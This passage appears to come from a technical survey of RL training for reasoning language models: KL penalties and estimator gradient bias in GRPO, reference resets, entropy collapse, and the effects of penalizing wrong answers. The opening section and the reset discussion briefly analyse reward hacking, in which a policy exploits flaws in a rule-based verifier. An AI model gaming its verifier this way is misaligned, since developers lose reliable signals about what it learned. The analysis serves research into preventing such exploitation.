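*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it started. Dr. GRPO omits the penalty because a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays equally accurate however far the policy drifts. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

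The first argument shows that a strong penalty would hinder training, but not that all drift is useful. ByteDance also didn't test removing the KL term separately, and its list of changes that raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 50 doesn't include it.

The second argument is sound if the verifier checks everything that matters, but verifiers rarely do. Suppose the reference model solves a problem properly in 10% of its answers and exploits a flaw in the verifier in 0.1%. Both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1, so the best policy under the penalty keeps the ratio at 100 to 1. Without the penalty, a policy that always exploits the flaw scores as well as one that always solves the problem properly. The penalty loses this protective effect on problems where the reference model exploits a flaw more often than it finds a proper solution. The protection is also incomplete in practice, since Tülu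 3 overoptimized on constraint-following prompts despite its KL penalty.

Verifiers also don't usually measure readability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages despite a KL penalty in training, but the penalty's coefficient was tiny and the reference model kept changing. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding a language reward for R1 made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Rewarding the specific quality is probably better here than applying a general penalty, provided that developers know in advance what might go wrong.

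*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that the penalty is also meant to prevent forgetting, and traces its use in sequence models to a 2017 method for retaining what a model had learned from data before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together in a single stage also avoids the forgetting that often occurs when these are trained in successive stages.

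### In the reward or in the loss

PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token:

$$r_t=r_\varphi(q,o_{\le t})-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})},$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the reward model's score. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds the penalty to the loss. Shao and colleagues chose this to keep the advantage calculation simple. If GRPO subtracted the penalty before normalizing, a group of eight correct answers would no longer have equal rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn tiny differences in KL into full-sized advantages. With the penalty in the loss, such a group has zero advantages and the KL term alone pulls the model back towards the reference.

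*DeepSeek-R1* adds that PPO's version may penalize length, because the per-token penalties add up over the answer. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token and $\beta$ is 0.04, an answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.4 points and one of 10,000 tokens loses 4, which exceeds a reward of 1 for being correct. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of each answer, so it does not grow with length.

However, Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a penalty on the divergence between whole answers should take later tokens into account. If a token continues the reasoning instead of ending the answer, more tokens follow, and each can diverge from the reference. PPO includes the penalties on these later tokens in the earlier token's advantage, while GRPO penalizes each token only for its own divergence. The pressure toward shorter answers is therefore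 part of the exact penalty, not a mistake in PPO, though it may be unwelcome when the aim is longer reasoning.

### Estimating the divergence from one token

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so practitioners estimate it from sampled tokens during training. They use three estimates, known as K1, K2 and K3, and GRPO uses K3. Let $r$ now stand for the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's.

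The earlier two-token example shows how the estimators differ. The reference gives each token a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. For the second token, $r=0.5/0.1=5$, and K3 is $5-\ln 5-1=2.39$. The last column averages the values for the two tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The true divergence is 0.368.

| Estimate | Formula | Token at 0.9 | Token at 0.1 | Average |
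|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\log r$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| K2 | $\frac12(\log r)^2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| K3 | $r-\log r-1$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

K1 and K3 are correct on average, unlike K2. K3 also usually varies less between samples than K1, so it is a good choice for measuring drift.

### Why the right value can give the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, however, and a correct estimate of the value does not guarantee a correct gradient. Write $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for the direction that makes the sampled token more likely, also called the score. The reference model is fixed, so $\nabla r=-r\,s$ and $\nabla(-\log r)=s$. Differentiating K3 for a token that has already been sampled gives

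$$\nabla(r-\log r-1)=(1-r)\,s.$$

As in the earlier argument for baselines, $s$ averages zero over the policy's own samples. In the remaining term, multiplying by $r$ replaces the policy's probabilities with those of the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-r)\,s\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\Vert\pi_\theta)$, whereas the intended penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{ref})$, which averages over the policy's samples. Changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples, and differentiating on fixed samples misses that effect. The full gradient of any such estimate $\hat K$ is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\hat K+\hat K s]$, and GRPO uses only the first term.

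In the two-token example, let the only parameter be the log-odds of the first token. The correct gradient of the KL divergence is 0.198. Differentiating K3 gives 0.400, about twice as much, and differentiating K1 gives zero, which means no penalty. Differentiating K2 gives the correct 0.198, even though its estimate of the divergence itself is wrong.

Both directions of the divergence are zero when the policy equals the reference, but they balance reward and drift differently. Under the reversed penalty, Tang and Munos show that the best policy is $\beta\pi_{ref}/(\lambda-R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\lambda$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The following table applies both formulas to a single choice with rewards of 1 and 0, starting from a 1% chance of being correct:

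| $\beta$ | Best success rate, intended penalty | Best success rate, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

The reversed penalty is looser than the original when $\beta$ is large and stricter when $\beta$ is small, so a value tuned for one version may not suit the other.

### What the error did in experiments

Tang and Munos found this error in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source training libraries. They first tested its effects on simulated choices between 100 options. Differentiating K3 reduced the divergence from the reference, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, differentiating K3 led to a different final policy than the correct gradient did. Differentiating K1 let the policy drift at random.

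With language models, the effect depended on how far the policy was from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, K3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given amount of drift as the correct token-level gradient. They suggest that the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the models are close. They then used KL divergence alone to train the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 reduced it only a little. The error is therefore likely to matter more in long runs with a fixed reference, though Tang and Munos did not test such a run.

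Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with an RLOO baseline and coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They put K1 or K3 either in the reward or in the loss:

| Estimate and placement | Correct gradient for whole answers? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
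| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | No | Stable |

K1 in the reward also produced more accurate final models than K3 in the loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's relative gains in accuracy were 6.2% on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in science.

The same coefficient does not restrain the model equally with K1 in the reward as with K3 in the loss, which may explain part of the gap. But K1 in the reward also led at larger coefficients. Shah and colleagues also tested each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing part of the gradient. Both combinations beat K3 in the loss alone, so the biased gradient is a plausible cause of the gap. However, the MATH answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so these results don't show whether K1's pressure on length would hurt a model that needs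 tens of thousands.

K3 can cause bigger problems when the penalty applies to a whole answer. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested this on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing from left to right. K3 caused gradient spikes, and K1 let the policy drift until training became unstable. Training remained stable only with K2. K3 contains a probability ratio, which can become very large for a whole answer, while K2 uses only the logarithm of that ratio.

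*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a simple fix called k3+, which combines K3's value with K2's gradient. This is correct for a single token if the current policy sampled it. All these estimates become biased if the policy has changed since sampling, although K2's bias should generally be smaller, according to the study.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction

*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects both the missing part of the gradient and the change since sampling. It multiplies K3 by the importance ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{old}$ and differentiates the product. Since $\nabla\rho=\rho\,s$,

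$$\nabla\big[\rho\,(r-\log r-1)\big]=\rho\,(r-\log r-1)\,s+\rho\,(1-r)\,s=-\rho\,\log r\;s.$$

The terms in $r$ cancel, leaving a term in $\log r$. The ratio $\rho$ is useful even on the first update, when it equals 1, because differentiating it supplies the part of the gradient that GRPO leaves out.

The correction makes the most difference for tokens that have become very unlikely. Suppose a token's probability is 0.1 under the reference model, was 0.01 when the token was sampled, and is now 0.0001. Then $r$ is 1,000, and the original K3 pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 999. With the correction, $\rho=0.01$ and the weight is only 0.07. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the large weights cause noisy updates that gradually make the model's answers worse and training unstable.

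DeepSeek calls the new estimate unbiased, but this holds only for the next token after a given text. Like the original, it ignores a token's effect on later divergence. DeepSeek introduced the correction along with other changes meant to stabilize training, so it is unclear how much the correction itself contributed.

The same report advises choosing the penalty's strength by domain. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could improve performance in mathematics. This is a practitioner's observation without published scores, but it is consistent with the controlled experiments.

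### Coefficients and reference resets

| Recipe | Source of reward | $\beta$ | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | Learned reward model | 0.04 | Fixed within each round of training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Verifier | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DAPO (2025) | Verifier | 0 | None |

How strict the KL penalty is depends on more than its coefficient. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation at least doubles the advantages but leaves the KL term unchanged, which makes the penalty relatively weaker. Groups that are all correct or all wrong have zero advantage, but the KL term still acts on them, so its share of the update grows as these groups become more common.

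DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy because thousands of training steps can take the policy far from its starting point. Immediately after the replacement, the two are identical and the KL penalty is zero. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves from the new reference, but no longer how far it moves from the original model.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how much resetting the reference model weakens the KL penalty. If training reaches the best policy before every reset, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds, the result matches one round with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contain 26 periods of 400, so its coefficient of 0.001 would amount to about 0.00004. Real training rarely converges in each period,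 so this is only a rough guide.

Resets also did better than this calculation predicts. In the study's RLHF experiments, resetting the reference and lowering $\beta$ gave similar reward-model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The path of training therefore matters, as well as the final balance between reward and drift. No comparable result shows that resets reduce the exploitation of verifiers. Resets also make any bad behavior the policy has learned by that point part of the new reference.

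*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a moving average of the policy as the reference, which follows the policy gradually instead of in jumps.

Recipes published in 2026 still differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *DeepTool* sets the KL coefficient to 0, while Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, use 0.01 for their GRPO baseline and call it the default. ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training, combines a KL penalty with resets. Shah and colleagues observed that the training library Prime-RL appeared to have dropped its KL loss.

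### Training with and without the penalty

When the model being trained also generates the answers, the evidence favors a weak penalty or none. In Shah and colleagues' runs on MATH, smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy with both stable versions of the penalty. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs without running them. On that task, training without a penalty beat all four versions with a coefficient of 0.1.

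The result changed in asynchronous training, where the model that generates the answers lags behind the one being updated. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with lags of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss kept it stable at a coefficient of only 0.005. The same was true of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a lag of 10. These runs used Dr. GRPO, so the penalty can stabilize a method under conditions it wasn't designed for. The runs don't show whether stricter limits on the importance ratio would have worked as well.

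The evidence is less clear on whether keeping the model close to its starting point preserves its other abilities. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy on the college science questions too, even though the model had trained only on mathematics. But the science questions require reasoning similar to that in the training problems, and the Qwen runs lasted only 250 steps, so the results are weak evidence about whether the model would forget how to write well or follow instructions.

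Tülu 3 reports the opposite result on a broader set of evaluations, where weakening the penalty generally lowered the average score. That model had already gone through instruction and preference training, so it may have had more abilities that further training could damage than a base model like Qwen2.5-7B. A penalty is therefore easier to justify for a general assistant than for a model specialized in mathematics, but the evidence comes from different models, algorithms and ranges of $\beta$. A direct test would train the same assistant with and without the penalty and measure abilities unrelated to the reward.

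### Other ways to limit drift

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a training question. Zhou and colleagues found that the probabilities of the training questions kept drifting during GRPO even while the KL divergence on answers stayed low. Their method, ERPO, replaces the usual penalty on answers with a penalty on changes in the question probabilities, and gives more weight to questions that are typical under the starting model.

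Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 240 steps and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. ERPO scored 33.6%, compared with 27.4% for GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01. ERPO removes the KL penalty on answers but also adds two new components, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the penalty. Zhou and colleagues also assume that keeping the question probabilities stable preserves earlier abilities.

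Another option is to measure the distance between the models differently. *Beyond KL Divergence* (Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu, 2026) tests several alternatives. The simplest is half the sum of squared differences between the two models' token probabilities, which in the two-token example is $\frac12(0.4^2+0.4^2)=0.16$. This measure depends on absolute changes in probability, so a token that falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds only 0.00005, even though it is now 100 times less likely.

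On GSM8K, this penalty raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 81.2% with Dr. GRPO to 86.7%. The gain is large, but it may not come from the choice of divergence. *Beyond KL Divergence* says that all existing group-based methods use KL, but DAPO and the original Dr. GRPO have no KL penalty. If the baseline also had none, the experiment compared a penalty with no penalty. Each update also used only 16 answers, so the gradients were noisy and almost any limit on the updates might have helped. The study also used an evolutionary search over 180 training runs to find better divergences, but randomly initialized ones gave most of the same benefit.

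## Entropy collapse and the effect of penalizing wrong answers

Clipping and KL penalties limit how much training changes the model but do not ensure that its answers stay varied. GRPO needs that variety because it learns only from differences between the answers in a group. In most runs, entropy falls quickly and the answers become alike, which researchers call entropy collapse. In others, entropy rises until the text is incoherent. Wrong answers contribute to both failures, and researchers disagree about whether penalizing them protects variety or destabilizes training.

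### How success makes answers alike

Suppose a model starts a geometry problem with algebra 80% of the time and with a diagram 20% of the time. Algebra succeeds more often, so training rightly makes it more likely. When the chance of a diagram is 20%, 97% of groups of 16 solutions contain at least one that starts with a diagram. When that chance falls to 1%, only 15% of groups do, so training rarely tests whether diagrams would now work better. Rewarding tokens that are already likely therefore removes comparisons that could later correct the preference for algebra.

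Verma recorded entropy falling from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps in a small search agent. Rewards within each group became more alike and learning stalled, though training did not crash.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Over runs of 2,400 updates, the first 200 accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 accounted for 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain, so both entropy and accuracy changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

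A model with low entropy also tends to be overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severe the entropy collapse, the less the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### The fitted law linking accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues fitted validation accuracy $R$ to average token entropy $H$ with the formula

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

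where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ at zero entropy. The gain still available at any point is $a(e^H-1)$. If a run starts with an entropy of 0.6 and has reached 0.1, it has already made 87% of the gain that the law allows.

With constants fitted to only the first 36 training steps, the formula predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, a method that also rewards individual steps of a solution, followed the same curve, so the choice among these ways of computing advantages didn't change how much accuracy the models gained for a given loss of entropy.

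These predictions are better evidence than the close fit, because a curve with two constants can often fit two quantities that change quickly and then level off together. But the law does not show that low entropy causes the plateau. When Cui and colleagues controlled entropy directly, they found no relationship between its level and accuracy. They also note that other researchers saw different patterns with other starting models or off-policy data. The ceiling therefore applies to training without entropy control, and a different training method may exceed it.

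### Why entropy usually falls

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If an update changes the logit of token $a$ by $\Delta z_a$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big).$$

Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones. In a simplified model where every token in every context has its own adjustable logit, a policy gradient step changes the logit of token $a$ by $\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(a)$ is the token's probability, and $A(a)$ is its advantage. Whether entropy falls then depends on whether likely tokens tend to have higher advantages.

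Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and advantages of +0.1 and −0.4. The covariance between $\log\pi$ and $\pi A$ is +0.035, so entropy falls. If the advantages are instead −0.1 and +0.4, the covariance is −0.035 and entropy rises. Rewarding a rare token or penalizing a common one therefore makes the model's output more varied.

Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete answer as a single choice. It stayed positive throughout and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was highest on easy questions, where the model's preferred answer is usually right. Much of the fall in entropy is therefore a normal result of learning, and becomes a problem only when the model still needs to explore answers to harder questions.

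### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues then looked for the individual tokens that contribute most. For each token $y_i$ in a batch, they computed

$$c_i=\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average $c_i$ was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.654.

Their first remedy, Clip-Cov, drops a random 0.02% of all tokens from the update, choosing only from those with $c_i$ between 1 and 5. The second, KL-Cov, keeps every token but adds a KL penalty towards the sampling policy for those with the highest $c_i$. It applied to 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter one. The averages below cover seven mathematics benchmarks:

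| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 30.8 |

KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where GRPO's plateaued. The gains were much larger on the bigger model, perhaps because it had more unused ability to explore. However, Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on the AMC competition problems at both model sizes.

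The most extreme values of $c_i$ probably come from unlikely tokens in wrong answers, although Cui and colleagues emphasize likely tokens with high advantages. With eight answers per group, no advantage exceeds 2.65, and a log-probability cannot exceed zero. A token from a correct answer could therefore reach 5.654 only if the average entropy were above 2, and the healthy level in Verma's search agent was about 0.7. An unlikely token with a negative advantage can easily reach that value. Both remedies may work largely by protecting unlikely tokens from penalties.

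Verma's experience supports Clip-Cov, with reservations. In the search agent, clip-higher alone only delayed the fall in entropy. With Clip-Cov added, entropy declined slowly from 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750 instead of collapsing. In another run with Clip-Cov, however, the answers later became very short, so the method does not prevent every kind of collapse.

### When entropy rises instead

The traditional way to preserve variety is an entropy bonus, which adds $\alpha H$ to the objective. Cui and colleagues found that $\alpha$ values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy stayed stable, but accuracy was no better than with their other baselines. A KL penalty towards the reference model also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy.

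An entropy bonus can make entropy explode. Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, so the bonus raises the probability of unlikely tokens whether or not they make sense. Even a small chance of nonsense at each token matters in a long answer. If that chance is 0.1%, an answer of 5,000 tokens contains at least one nonsense token more than 99% of the time, and the model has to continue from text that includes it. Once all the answers in a group are wrong, the verifier provides no signal to oppose the bonus, so the bonus keeps raising entropy unless the recipe discards such groups.

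Verma concludes that no fixed entropy bonus can work, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. That claim is too strong, since a run with a fixed bonus of 0.005 was stable, though doubling the bonus made entropy explode.

Clip-higher is more selective because it allows larger probability increases only for tokens from correct answers. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the two clipping limits. The covariance argument explains both effects if clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. Clipping at the upper limit removes rewards for these tokens that would have raised entropy, while clipping at the lower limit removes penalties that would have lowered it.

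In Cui and colleagues' experiments, clip-higher raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined. Raising entropy is therefore not enough by itself to sustain gains in accuracy.

### Where the probability goes after a penalty

A negative advantage lowers the probability of the sampled token, and other tokens gain what it loses. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, show that the outcome depends on how the sampled token's probability $p_s$ compares with

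$$C(p)=\sum_j p_j^2,$$

which is the average probability of a token drawn from the distribution. They call the sampled token a peak if $p_s$ is at least $C(p)$ and a valley if it is lower. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the probability of any other token $i$ by approximately

$$\Delta p_i\approx\eta A\,p_i\big(C(p)-p_s-p_i\big).$$

Consider three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Here $C(p)$ is 0.46, so only the first is a peak, and the entropy is 0.90. The table gives the exact result of one update with an advantage of +1 or −1, using a large step ($\eta=1$) to make the changes visible:

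| Sampled token | Advantage | New probabilities | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (0.60) | +1 | 0.74, 0.18, 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Valley (0.10) | +1 | 0.41, 0.28, 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Peak (0.60) | −1 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Valley (0.10) | −1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 | 0.69 |

Penalizing the likely token moves probability from it to the alternatives. Penalizing the unlikely token instead concentrates probability on the likely one, which gains 0.11. That is more than the 0.07 the penalized token loses, because the middle token loses probability too. Repeated penalties on unlikely tokens can therefore make a model nearly deterministic, even if its most likely token is never rewarded.

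### Training on one kind of token at a time

YSS and colleagues tested these predictions by training SmolLM3-3B on mathematics while leaving most tokens out of the loss:

| Tokens kept in the loss | Result |
|---|---|
| Peaks in correct answers | Stable, but reward soon levelled off |
| Valleys in correct answers | Entropy rose and training collapsed |
| Peaks in wrong answers | Entropy rose and training collapsed |
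| Valleys in wrong answers | Reward often rose early, then training collapsed at low entropy |
| All peaks | Rapid collapse |
| All valleys | More stable, but lower reward than with all correct answers |
| All tokens in wrong answers | Fast learning, then collapse |
| All tokens in correct answers | About as good as DAPO |

When training collapsed at high entropy, the model drifted into unrelated material, and when it collapsed at low entropy, the model repeated malformed phrases. The changes in entropy matched the theory, and Qwen3-4B showed similar trends. But masking so many tokens also removes updates that normally balance each other. The collapse of a run trained only on valleys in correct answers, for example, doesn't mean that those tokens are harmful in ordinary training.

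In a separate experiment, YSS and colleagues tightened the clipping of wrong-answer tokens in DAPO. SmolLM3-3B's entropy rose, and training on OTT-QA, a question-answering dataset, collapsed. The tighter clipping had mostly removed penalties on unlikely tokens, which had been holding entropy down. This result casts doubt on the idea that collapse comes simply from moving too far from the sampling policy. It also suggests that tighter clipping, which helps when entropy is too low, can do harm when entropy is already rising.

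Their method, winner advantage policy optimization (WAPO), computes advantages from the whole group but updates the model only on answers with positive advantages. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of $q$, the expected update is approximately

$$(1-q)\,\nabla q.$$

Wrong answers still affect the baseline, so questions that the model always solves produce no update.

YSS and colleagues compared WAPO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO on four datasets and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, for up to 600 training steps. WAPO stayed stable in every setting, while DAPO collapsed in several and GRPO in one. The gains were clearest on questions that require searching for several facts. On OTT-QA, WAPO beat the next-best stable method by 9.9% with Qwen3-4B and 3.2% with Gemma3-4B.

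In mathematics, WAPO roughly matched the other methods, though it sometimes learned more slowly at first. However, after training on other mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.4% on AIME 2025 with WAPO and 45.1% with GRPO. YSS and colleagues used very loose clipping for the baselines, with $\varepsilon$ set to 9 for GRPO, because those settings performed well. They did not compare WAPO with Clip-Cov or KL-Cov, which might have stabilized training without discarding the wrong answers.

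### Lazy likelihood displacement

Wrong answers often contain correct steps, so penalizing these answers can also make it harder to learn correct ones. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight begin with the same step, the updates to that step cancel (2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 before rounding), even if both correct answers depend on it.

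In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of a correct answer barely rises, or falls, after training. They measured it by sampling eight answers to a question, making one GRPO update, and recording the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. They restored the original weights before moving to the next question.

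In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the correct answers to many questions became less likely. In two Qwen models, many correct answers became barely more likely. Removing the penalties on wrong answers usually raised the probability of correct answers much more. The questions where this probability rose least had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format.

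The cancellation explains why a shared step stalls, but not why a correct answer loses probability. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to similarities in the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes the next token. If a wrong answer and a correct one produce similar hidden states, changing the weights to make the wrong answer less likely tends to make the correct one less likely too.

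Such a loss is not always harmful, because training aims to raise the total probability of correct answers, which can rise even as one way of writing a solution becomes less common. Removing all penalties also lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score by 1.3% compared with GRPO. Deng and colleagues' method, NTHR, therefore weakens only the penalties on tokens that most reduce the probability of the group's correct answers. It improved mathematics results in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

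### The collapse sequence in search agents

The problem is more serious when a model repeatedly calls a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions from Wikipedia and observed three phases:

1. The reward rose, but the probability of correct answers stayed almost constant.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising.
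3. After about step 120, it fell sharply, the gradients became very large, and the reward collapsed.

Entropy also rose slowly and then surged before the collapse. Answer length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so neither longer answers nor more searching explains the failure.

Shared first steps explain part of it. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search. GRPO still penalized that search whenever the final answer was wrong. Search results also put unfamiliar text into the context, and the more searches an answer contained, the lower the probability the model gave its own words. Deng and colleagues call the result a "death spiral", in which unlikely wrong answers produce larger gradients and those gradients make correct answers less likely too.

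The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a penalty when training makes useful text less likely. It covers every answer with a non-negative advantage, including those in groups where all answers received the same reward. The penalty applies only if an action as a whole, such as a search query, has become less likely since it was sampled, and then only to the tokens in it that became less likely. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training collapsed around step 200 without LLDS and around step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but remained stable with a weight of 0.2.

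The scores below are the share of exactly matching answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets. Since every GRPO run collapsed within 300 steps, the GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse:

| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| 3B Base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| 3B Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| 7B Base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| 7B Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

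A variant that encourages further searches by protecting the final answer less strongly raised the 3B base model's score to 0.440. The study's abstract gives the gain as 45.2%, but the gain calculated from the scores is 41%.

The order of events and the effect of the fix both support the explanation. However, LLDS also keeps the model close to the policy that sampled its answers, so another limit on drift might also have prevented the collapse. The GRPO scores come from an earlier project that allowed four turns instead of three, so the comparison isn't exact. In that project, PPO scored 0.431 on the 7B base model, well above GRPO. PPO may have been more stable because its critic can assign credit to a useful search even if the final answer is wrong.

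### Training on wrong answers alone

Other experiments give penalties a much better record. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, using 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives accuracy on one attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, which reflects how much variety remains:

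| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO's accuracy with one attempt per problem. It also kept entropy near its original level, whereas training on correct answers made entropy fall quickly. The differences on AIME are weak evidence because they amount to only a few problems, but the loss of variety on MATH is much harder to attribute to chance.

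Zhu and colleagues argue that a penalty shifts probability from the sampled mistake to alternatives that are already fairly likely under the model. It hardly changes the probability of tokens that are almost certain, such as those required by grammar. It also has no further effect on a question once the model stops getting it wrong.

Mu and colleagues found similar results with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On four benchmarks outside the training domain, their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1% after training on wrong answers, 44.1% after correct answers and 44.9% after both. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on correct answers alone lowered its AIME 2024 score from 55.3% to 49.2%, while training on wrong answers left it at 54.9%. Training on correct answers was clearly better, however, at helping the models fit their reasoning into the 8,192-token limit used in training.

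### Why the results conflict

Zhu and colleagues' objectives for correct and wrong answers differ only by a constant. The probabilities of all correct and all wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for correct ones by the same amount. With unlimited fresh samples and exact gradients, training on either objective would give the same updates. The differences between them must therefore come from limited samples and from how each method computes its update.

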